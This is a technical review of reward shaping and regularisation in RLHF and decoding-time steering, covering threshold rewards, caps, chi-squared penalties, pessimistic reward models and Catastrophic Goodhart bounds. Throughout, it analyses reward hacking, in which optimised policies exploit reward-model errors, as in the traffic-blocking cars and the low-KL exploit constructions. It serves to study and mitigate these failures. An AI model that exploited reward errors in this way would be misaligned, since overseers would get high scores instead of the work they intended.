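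The theorem is about complete responses, whereas this cut-off separates next tokens by their scores on unfinished text. The cut-off always lies between the best and worst candidates' scores, so some tokens get a high reward at every position, however good or bad the text already is. To avoid exaggerating trivial differences, Wang and colleagues replace B with the range of the candidates' scores whenever that range is smaller. For Controlled Decoding, they use 1.5 times the range of the ten sampled responses. In ARGS, shaping therefore redistributes the differences between candidates without ever widening the gap between the best and worst. With α = 2, it magnifies differences near the cut-off if the scores span more than 2 points and shrinks them if they span less.

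In a larger departure, the experiments limit k to 2 when computing the cut-off, for numerical stability. With B = 15 and a reward strength of 0.5, the largest setting used with ARGS, k should be about 1,800. If scores followed a normal distribution, the exact cut-off would be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, whereas k = 2 puts it only 0.28 standard deviations above. The limit is sensible, because ten samples are too few to locate a level that one response in 200 exceeds. But the resulting cut-off is the best one for a B/β of 0.69, and the rewards on either side of it can differ by ten times as much.

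### Results

Wang and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 prompts each from HH-RLHF and SHP, a collection of Reddit posts with ranked replies. They used public reward models from the Skywork series as the utility. They compared the soft threshold with the unshaped score and with two simple transformations, both computed from ten samples. Min-max rescales the scores linearly to run from 0 to B. Mean-std subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which sets no limit on the result.

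All methods used greedy decoding. The reward strength was 0.5 for ARGS and 1.5 for Controlled Decoding, the values at which the unshaped score worked best before any reward hacking or over-steering. The table gives average reward-model scores and, in the last column, the share of 300 prompts on which GPT-4 rated the soft-threshold answer at least as highly as the unshaped one.

| Prompts, model and decoder | Base policy | Unshaped | Min-max | Mean-std | Soft threshold | Win or tie against unshaped |
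|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, Controlled Decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| SHP, Qwen, Controlled Decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

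The soft threshold has the highest score in every row, 0.10 to 0.32 above the unshaped score. Measures of repetition and relevance to the prompt barely changed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 0.10 higher wins 52.5% of comparisons and one that scores 0.32 higher wins 58%, so the improvements are consistent but modest.

Controlled Decoding has no rows for Llama because it failed on that model before any shaping was applied. With the Skywork reward model, scores fell as soon as steering began. With UltraRM-13B, another public reward model, the best gain was 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that the value function did not generalise to the test prompts. The failure doesn't count against the threshold reward, but only two settings, both with Qwen, remain as evidence that shaping helps a learned value function.

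In a further test with Gemma-2-27B, ARGS and 600 prompts, the average score was −7.74 for the base policy, −6.80 with the unshaped reward, −6.48 with min-max and −6.31 with the soft threshold. Min-max, which only rescales linearly at each step, achieved about two-thirds of the soft threshold's gain over the unshaped reward. Much of the benefit with the larger model therefore came from adjusting the steering strength to the spread of the scores, and less from the shape of the threshold.

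Finding the cut-off adds negligible computation. It takes about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token answer, while ARGS itself takes 14 seconds in one of the paper's measurements and nearly 30 in another. ARGS spends most of that time running the reward model on every candidate. Doubling the number of candidates to 20 raised the shaped score from 3.33 to 3.40 on HH-RLHF with Qwen, but nearly doubled the response time.

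### How much the scores prove

The reward model that produced these averages also guided the decoding, so a method that exploited its errors would score well too. GPT-4's ratings are only a weak check on this. The win-or-tie rates, including those against min-max and mean-std, range from 59.3% to 76.0%, but they count ties in the method's favour. Two equally good methods that tied on a third of prompts would each get 67%, which is the soft threshold's average against the unshaped reward. Ties may well have been common because GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, but Wang and colleagues do not report them separately. Ties are a less likely explanation for the highest rates, because equally good methods would have to tie on about half of all prompts to reach 76%.

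Khanov and colleagues used the same measure when they introduced ARGS, but they compared ARGS with ordinary decoding. The ratings here only compare steering methods with each other, so they don't show that GPT-4 prefers the shaped answers to those of the unsteered model.

Scoring the answers with a second reward model is more informative. The soft threshold kept its lead in all three such tests.

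| Setting | Guiding model | Scoring model | Unshaped | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, Controlled Decoding | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The first test pairs two models from the same developer, which may share some errors. The lead almost disappears in the last test, whose two models are the most independent. Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM-13B ranked 40% of response pairs in opposite orders, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and agreed on the best of ten responses for only 20% of prompts. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama disagreed on 31% of pairs. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the small gain to this mismatch in preferences. The mismatch also means that a provider who picks the wrong one of two respectable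 reward models may gain very little from shaping.

The paper gives no error bars, but another of its tests roughly indicates the chance variation. Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward model's scores during ARGS decoding, then scored the finished answers without noise. With the soft threshold, the final score barely changed, going from 3.33 to 3.31 on HH-RLHF and staying at 3.40 on SHP. With the unshaped reward, it fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on HH-RLHF but rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on SHP. Noise should not improve the answers, so differences of 0.05 can probably arise by chance, and the smallest lead in the main results is only twice that.

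One of the published examples suggests another explanation for part of the gain. Asked for advice by a nervous first-time conference speaker, Qwen with the unshaped reward plans its reply aloud until the text is cut off. With the soft threshold, it starts giving advice almost at once. If this happens often, shaping may raise scores partly by removing a preamble, which a developer could do more cheaply with an instruction in the prompt. (Other examples show a clearer benefit, such as refusing a harmful request that the unshaped version starts to answer.)

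### Whether the threshold itself is responsible

A fairer test of the theorem replaces the estimated cut-off with the plain average of the ten scores and keeps everything else the same. On SHP with Qwen, this change lowered the score from 3.40 to 3.30 with ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 with Controlled Decoding. Both cut-offs beat the unshaped reward. With Controlled Decoding, both also beat the simple cap, which had removed nearly all of the gain.

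The difference is surprisingly large, given that limiting k to 2 keeps the estimated cut-off close to the mean. For ARGS, the two versions may also differ in how they weight the ten candidate tokens. The plain average, as the paper defines it, counts them equally, whereas the estimated cut-off weights them by probability, so an unlikely token with an extreme score would shift the average much more than the cut-off. Wang and colleagues also used the same B and α for both versions rather than setting them separately.

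The comparison omits Preference As Reward, the sigmoid reward that did well in Fu and colleagues' training experiments. Wang and colleagues argue that such methods need scores for the trained model's responses, which don't exist when a developer steers a fixed model. But Preference As Reward takes its reference scores from the starting model, so the ten base-policy samples would have been enough to compute it. The mean threshold is the closest to it of the methods tested.

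The effect of α is the clearest sign that the decoders do not follow the exact theory. Under the exact tilt, the hard threshold gives the highest average utility at every B. In the experiments, this held only when B was small. When B was large, the score first rose with α and then fell. Wang and colleagues explain that a large, abrupt reward for a few tokens pulls the text too far from what the base policy would write. They chose B between 8 and 15 and α between 1 and 2. The best results therefore came from large ranges and gentle curves, where the theorem is the least useful guide.

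A provider therefore has to tune both numbers. Wang and colleagues used separate validation prompts to try 15 combinations for the soft threshold and five values of B for min-max. The unshaped reward had no extra settings to tune. To test how sensitive the method is, they ran ARGS with the settings that worked best for Controlled Decoding. On HH-RLHF, the score fell from 3.33 to 3.24, no better than min-max. On SHP it stayed at 3.40, but only because the two decoders had the same best settings. Small changes did less harm. On HH-RLHF with Llama, for example, raising α from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score from 2.04 to 1.94, still above the unshaped 1.87.

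### Use in training

Wang and colleagues suggest applying the method to training algorithms such as GRPO but did not try it. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), a later paper on steering fixed models, describes ARGS in its original, unshaped form as a baseline.

GRPO would need some adaptation. Its original form divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the gap between rewards of 0 and B no longer depends on B, and B no longer limits how far the model moves. A developer would have to drop the division or control drift through β alone. The cut-off also depends on samples from the base policy, but GRPO samples from the model being trained, so the developer would have to compute the cut-offs beforehand or sample from both models.

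Results with another reward shape suggest that a bounded curve may not be enough to keep training stable. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) tests a bounded curve that penalises below-average responses more than it rewards above-average ones. This curve matched or slightly improved on ordinary GRPO's reward, but tended to increase the KL divergence. Reversing the asymmetry gave no consistent gain. *MDP-GRPO* interprets this as evidence that the benefit came from the heavier penalties, not the bounded shape. A stronger KL penalty on updates from below-average responses reduced the divergence and kept the reward competitive.

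## Errors in the reward model that bounds do not remove

Capping, the log-sigmoid and the threshold reward change how differences in score translate into differences in reward, but none gives a higher-scoring response a lower reward. If the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, the transformed reward therefore keeps that order or, at best, ties them.

### Pairs in the wrong order

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base policy, and the proxy reward scores the worse one 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the exponential tilt makes the worse answer exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, times as common as the better one. This is the odds rule applied to a misranked pair, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states it for image generators. If the provider passes the scores through a function that never decreases, the gap can shrink to zero but can't change sign, so the odds of the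 worse answer against the better one never fall below those of the base policy. Halving the gap reduces the factor from about 148 to about 12, and a cap below both scores reduces it to 1. To make the worse answer less common than the better one, the provider needs information that the score does not contain.

GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, uses two other reward models to score how suspicious each image's proxy reward is. The score is the share of the other images in the batch that the image beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats on the other two models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but an average of 30% on the others scores 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total. It also periodically resets the reference model and gives extra weight to above-average images that look unlike the rest of their group.

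An idealised calculation shows what this selective penalty does. If the set of suspicious images and the reference stayed fixed, the optimum would give a suspicious image y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − r*)/β − 1)

where r* is the highest reward of any unsuspicious image. If an honest image can already earn the top reward, every suspicious image ends up at most 1/e, or 37%, as common as under the base policy. A misranked image can therefore become rarer, which no increasing transformation of the score could achieve relative to an equally likely better one. But nothing restrains the unsuspicious images, so the rest of the probability goes to whichever of them scores highest. This is a good reason for GARDO to include a separate bonus for diversity.

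He et al. tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the experiment below, the proxy reward checked whether an image contained the right objects in the right arrangement. PickScore and HPSv3 are reward models trained on human preferences, and neither was used in the training.

| Method | Proxy score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
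| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same proxy score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage to quality. Its two outside scores were still slightly below the base policy's, whereas training with the ordinary penalty raised both. On a second task, rendering text, GARDO matched the base policy's outside scores.

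The ordinary penalty can also limit improvement when the base policy is bad at the task. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. The base policy succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with the ordinary penalty at β = 0.04, 28% for one trained without a penalty, and 38% for GARDO.

GARDO relies on the auxiliary models not sharing the proxy's errors. If all three models overrate an oversaturated image, its suspicion score is low and it is not penalised.

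### When a few scores are enormously wrong

A misranked pair does limited harm if the scores are close. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and study the case where the error is enormous for a few responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

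The construction takes all the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for some constant c. Within this group, and among all the other responses, relative probabilities stay the same. The group's average reward is above t, so it adds at least about c to the overall average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t)·log((c/t)/P(reward > t))

For a heavy tail, −log P(reward > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table uses c = 10 to compare a heavy tail, where P(reward > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where P(reward > t) = e^(−t).

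| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every heavy-tailed row, the average proxy reward rises by about 15, even though at least 99% of the model's responses come from the same distribution as before. If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, its average returns to the base policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. The result covers language models because a model that writes token by token can produce any distribution over complete texts.

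For a heavy-tailed reward, the normaliser Z, which is the average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum. Z is finite for real models because they have a finite number of responses, but this result is still a good guide if the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

A cap removes this problem. If no reward exceeds 10 and none is below 0, giving 1% of the probability to exploits adds at most 0.1 to the average. A policy can gain more only by making exploits common, which incurs a large KL penalty. But exploits still receive the same top reward as the best honest responses, so the cap limits their reward without correcting their rank. The cap can also introduce an error when the true utility is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore huge losses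 if its rewards were clipped.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found an input that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and add only 0.02 to the average reward. They did not search every possible text, and later reward models may behave differently, but extreme scores do not seem to explain the reward hacking seen with models like these.

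### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility grows without bound as β falls to zero. The result requires independence, although they mention this condition in their discussion and not in the theorem's statement.

Kwa and colleagues show with an example that an error averaging zero at every level of utility is not enough to keep average utility growing as selection favours higher proxy scores. In the example, utility is normal with standard deviation 1. Mediocre responses, with utility between −1 and 1, get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre responses, because only their scores vary enough. They give 0 as the limit of average utility as the selected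 scores rise. The limit should be 1, since selection still favours the top of the mediocre range. In either case average utility stays bounded, whereas it could grow without limit if the error were independent of utility.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same effect on questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean for right answers but a wider spread for wrong ones. Best-of-N then improves at first and later gets worse. The best wrong score catches up with the best right one at roughly

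N = exp((difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²))

When the means differ by 1, this is about 7 for standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and about 270,000 for standard deviations of 1 and 1.2.

The exponential tilt has a similar turning point. In the case with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β − 0.625/β²). As β decreases, this factor peaks at about 1.5 when β = 1.25 and falls back to 1 when β = 0.625. At β = 0.33, the odds of a right answer are about a fifteenth of what they were before training. The reward model is the same at every setting, and it improves the odds when β is above 0.625.

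### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter journey times among human drivers. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

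This definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy never produces. It also excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the true reward multiplied by −1.

Let ρ be the correlation, and let G be the rise in the average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward rises by at least

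(G − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ

of its own standard deviations. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's responses. To derive the bound, standardise both rewards and write the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Whatever part of G is left must come from the true reward.

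Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

ρ·G − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²)

This bound is at least as high as the earlier one, but both become positive when G exceeds √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Liu and colleagues have therefore improved the estimate of the provider's gain, but their bound does not guarantee a gain in any additional cases.

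These formulas also apply to the threshold reward of Wang and colleagues. With normally distributed proxy scores and B/β = 2, this reward gives G = 0.79 and χ² = 1.22. If ρ is 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 if the error is independent normal noise. If ρ is below about 0.70, the provider has no guarantee of improvement.

The guarantee depends on a correlation that the provider usually can't measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strength using the true reward, which nobody can do in practice. Liu and colleagues instead tried several assumed correlations and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result, which for a chat model was a correlation of 0.4. They acknowledge that this makes the worst case harder to interpret. For a language model, the provider should also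 measure the correlation within each prompt, because a proxy that merely separates easy prompts from hard ones can have a high overall correlation and still rank every pair of answers to the same prompt incorrectly.

### What a chi-squared penalty controls

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to an exploit that the base policy produces once in a billion responses, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. A chi-squared limit also prevents the heavy-tailed construction whenever the proxy reward has a finite variance, because the average proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar limits for a family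 of divergences that lie between KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The family includes chi-squared divergence in the form log(1 + χ²).

A cap limits the largest ratio directly. It also keeps chi-squared divergence at or below (k − 1)²/(4k), where k = exp(B/β). This bound is 1.38 when B/β = 2. The table shows how common an exploit could become under this cap, and under separate limits on KL and chi-squared divergence, each set to the largest value the cap permits.

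| Base frequency of the exploit | KL at most 0.47 nats | Chi-squared at most 1.38 | Cap with B/β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 12% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| One in a million | 4.8% | 0.12% | 0.0007% |
| One in a billion | 2.9% | 0.004% | 0.0000007% |

The KL limit restricts an extremely rare exploit only slightly more than a rare one. The cap is by far the strictest limit, but it restricts a rare, excellent response just as much as an exploit. A chi-squared limit lets such a response become far more common, provided its total share stays small.

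Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a limit on chi-squared divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·max(r(x,y) − t(x), 0)

where t(x) is a cut-off that depends on the limit. Probabilities now grow in proportion to the reward above the cut-off, where the exponential tilt would make them grow exponentially. By the inversion formula, a provider who can't change the KL penalty can reach the same distribution by delivering β·log(r − t) for responses above the cut-off and minus infinity for the rest. The ranking above the cut-off stays as it was, so misranked pairs stay misranked, but large errors count for much less.

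The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty has been modest for chat models. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty was 0.27.

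The gains were larger in their simulations of longer tasks, but most of the improvement came from changing what the penalty compared, not from switching to chi-squared. In one simulation, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and slightly smaller doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels. With a KL penalty on each separate dose, the policy scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. When the KL penalty instead compared how often the two policies reached each combination of patient state and dose, the score rose to −48.9. Switching to chi-squared raised it only to −47.6. For a chatbot giving one response to a prompt, comparing separate actions is equivalent to comparing combinations of state and action.

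### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A provider can also correct the ranking itself by retraining the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

(average reward of its own best-of-N choices − average reward of a reference policy) + λ·(error in predicting the annotators' choices)

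The part in brackets lowers the scores of whatever the model currently ranks highest. The other part counteracts this wherever the annotators' comparisons support a high score, and λ sets the balance between the two. If an exploit scores highly only because no annotator ever compared anything like it, lowering its score barely worsens the fit to the comparisons, and the score can fall below that of an honest answer the exploit used to outrank.

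Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models for both the reward and the policy. A larger language model compared each summary with a human-written one. With best-of-64 sampling, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then trained policies using proximal policy optimisation, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference (nats) |
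|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward makes KL regularisation unnecessary. The bottom row shows that a policy can move very far from its starting point without collapsing, so distance alone is not evidence of reward hacking. But the best result is only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary reward with an ordinary penalty. Against six other models, the unpenalised PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons. The benefit was clearer in writing positive film reviews, where that policy scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best other method.

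The theory applies to best-of-N sampling and does not cover the unpenalised policy. The reward model learned to resist best-of-64, which moves at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, whereas the trained policy moved 114 nats. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the reward model matches the true reward exactly, that all rewards are bounded, and that the annotators' comparisons cover good policies well. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak. For rewards between −5 and 5, the bound at 95% confidence is uninformative until there are more than five million comparisons, even with the most favourable values for everything else in the formula.

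The method also assumes that annotators judge quality correctly. If they consistently prefer longer summaries to better ones, the comparisons support high scores for length, and pessimism does not correct this error.

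## When transforming the reward beats leaving it alone

Even when a provider fully trusts the utility, whether to transform it depends on what the provider has to limit. If the limit is on KL divergence, no transformation does better than the raw utility. If the limit is on the range of the reward, the threshold reward is best.

### With a limit on KL divergence

Let π_u be the exponential tilt by the raw utility at some β, and let K be its KL divergence from the base policy. The tilt maximises average utility minus β times the KL divergence, so every other policy π satisfies

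E_π[u] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π_u[u] − β·K

If π uses at most K nats of KL, its penalty is no larger than that of π_u, so its average utility cannot be higher. When both use exactly K nats, the average utility of π is lower by β·KL(π‖π_u). For almost any KL limit, some β makes K equal to that limit, because K rises continuously as β falls, until the model gives only top-scoring responses.

The same argument covers many prompts. If the limit is on the average KL over prompts, the best policy tilts by the raw utility with the same β for every prompt. Here β is the extra utility from one more nat of KL. If two prompts had different values of β, the provider could gain utility by moving some KL from the prompt with the lower β to the one with the higher β.

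Suppose utilities are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the KL divergence can average at most 0.47 nats across the two. With one common β, the first prompt uses 0.19 nats and the second 0.76, and average utility rises by 1.54. Using 0.47 nats on each prompt raises it by only 1.46.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, steer recommendations on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They set a KL limit for each decoding step and treat it as equivalent to a penalty with weight β. The two match at every step only if β varies from step to step. With a fixed β, steps whose candidates differ more in reward use more KL, which is better if total drift is what matters.

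### With a limit on reward range

The five-response example, with utilities from 0 to 4 and a base average of 1.52, shows how the winner changes with the limit. The fourth column gives the largest factor by which any response becomes more common.

| Policy | Reward range | KL from π_ref (nats) | Largest growth | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, rescaled to fit the range | 2β | 0.14 | 3.0 | 2.08 |
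| Threshold reward | 2β | 0.47 | 3.2 | 2.41 |
| Utility, at a higher reward strength | 3.9β | 0.47 | 6.5 | 2.55 |
| Only the top 31% of responses | Unlimited | 0.82 | 3.2 | 2.71 |

When the reward's range is limited to 2β, the threshold reward scores 2.41, which is 0.32 more than the rescaled utility, but it moves the model more than three times as far (0.47 nats). The raw utility does better than the threshold at 0.47 nats. It can match the threshold's score at only 0.35 nats, but this requires a range of about 3.3β, which exceeds the limit.

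The last row covers a third kind of limit, where the provider only requires that no response become more than M times as common. The best policy then multiplies the probabilities of the best responses by M until the total reaches one, and drops the rest. Sriraman and Block approximate this policy by returning a random response from the top 1/M of a sample. The policy allows the same growth as the threshold reward and gives a much higher average utility.

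A limit on reward range has a bigger drawback because it also restricts how far the probability of bad responses can fall. In the example, the policy under the threshold reward still gives the worst response 9% of the time. A range limit is therefore a poor choice for a provider who is concerned only about exploits. It makes more sense for one who also wants to keep the base policy's variety, or who has to supply rewards to an optimiser whose β and reward scale someone else controls.

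### Which limit guards against a wrong score

The equal-KL result is about the score the provider maximises, and that score may be wrong. Suppose one base-policy response in a thousand is an exploit with a score of 10 and a true utility of 0, and the five ordinary responses share the remaining probability in their usual proportions. The table compares the two rewards at a KL of 0.47 nats.

| Reward | Exploits | Average score | Average true utility |
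|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.9% | 2.85 | 1.96 |
| Threshold, range 2β | 0.3% | 2.43 | 2.40 |

Optimising the raw score gives a higher score, as the proof guarantees, but clearly lower true utility. The case for transforming a reward under a KL limit is strongest here, because the highest scores are the least trustworthy and the provider has reason to give up some of the score. The advantage depends on the error being large. If the exploit scored 4 instead of 10, optimising the raw score would make it only about twice as common as optimising the threshold would.

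### The political example again

In the political example, Wang and colleagues raise average utility by using rewards of 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, which has the same effect as lowering β to 1/3. With only two answers, just one policy favours the neutral answer at the same KL distance of 1.00 nats, so no reward could do better or worse at that distance.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on what β stands for. If β = 1 reflects the real harm from drift, the change makes things worse, because average utility minus the KL divergence falls from 1.16 to 0.69, below the base policy's 1.10. If β is just a setting, the provider could have lowered it instead of changing the reward. Wang and colleagues keep the reward strength moderate because high strengths lead to degenerate text. But by the scale rule, tripling the reward gap brings the same risk as tripling the strength.

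They reply that the threshold differs from prompt to prompt, so the method approximately gives each prompt a "customized reward strength". This differs from changing a single β, and with three or more answers it produces distributions that no β can. But under a limit on average KL, a customised strength is a disadvantage. In the example of two prompts with normally distributed utilities, the threshold reward with B/β = 2 uses 0.47 nats on each prompt and raises average utility by 1.18, compared with 1.54 for the raw utility at one common β. About 0.08 of the shortfall comes from dividing the KL evenly between the prompts, and the other 0.28 from treating all responses above the cut-off alike.

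The case for transforming the reward is stronger when scores are not comparable across prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on coding questions as on cooking questions for no good reason, using the same β for both will push the policy twice as hard on coding. The threshold reward removes this difference, but so would dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation.

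The experiments do not settle the matter, because they compare methods at equal reward strength instead of equal KL. As the test of caps showed, the average score can keep rising with reward strength while the answers get worse, so a method could score higher just by moving further from the base policy. A comparison at equal KL would be easy to add, because with greedy decoding the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the base policy's probability for the chosen response.

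### Measuring the best possible trade-off

A provider can work out the highest average reward available at each KL divergence before training anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilt by a reward r raises its average by exactly

β·[KL(π_r‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_r)]

The proof averages the reward, β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z, over the tilted policy and over the base policy, then subtracts the second average from the first. For the raw utility in the five-response example, β is about 1.04 and the two divergences are 0.47 and 0.51 nats, which gives the gain of 1.03.

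When scores are normally distributed, this formula is compatible with the earlier finding that reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence K, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present it as disproving that finding. The gain in the normal case is σ·√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This holds approximately for any distribution when K is small, so the formula also explains the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained.

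The formula needs the tilted policy, which nobody has before training, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a second version. If the provider tilts by r but measures success by another reward r′, the gain in r′ is

Cov(r′, exp(r/β)/Z)

with the covariance taken over the base policy's responses. To estimate it, the provider samples responses from the base policy, weights each by exp(r/β), and subtracts the plain average of r′ from the weighted one. The same weights give an estimate of the KL divergence. Repeating this for many values of β traces the whole curve, and about 1,000 responses per prompt are enough for most of it.

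Anyone choosing a transformation can set r to the transformed reward and r′ to the utility, then use the same sample to compare how the candidates would perform at equal KL. If r′ is instead a second, more trusted reward model, the sample shows the β at which the first model starts to do harm.

### Proxy rewards and ensembles

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate what a provider loses by tilting with a proxy instead of the true reward r*. Let e be the proxy's error on a response. The loss in average true reward is

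Cov(r*, w·(1 − exp(e/β)/c))

where w = exp(r*/β)/Z is the weight under the true reward and c is the average of exp(e/β) over the policy tilted by r*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that errors matter exponentially more as β falls, and that this explains reward hacking. The weights do grow that way, but the loss need not. If the proxy and the true reward have the same single best response, both policies end up giving it almost every time, and the loss shrinks to zero.

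Their upper bound on the loss is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base policy, multiplied by a factor that can be as large as exp(R/β)/β, where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor can reach about 220,000, so the bound is uninformative at the small values of β where reward hacking is most likely.

They use this bound to show that averaging n reward models shrinks the expected loss in proportion to 1/√n if the models' errors are independent and average zero on every response. But real reward models often share errors, such as overly high scores for long answers. If each model's error has standard deviation 1 and any two errors have correlation 0.5, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation to 0.79, and averaging any number cannot bring it below 0.71. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

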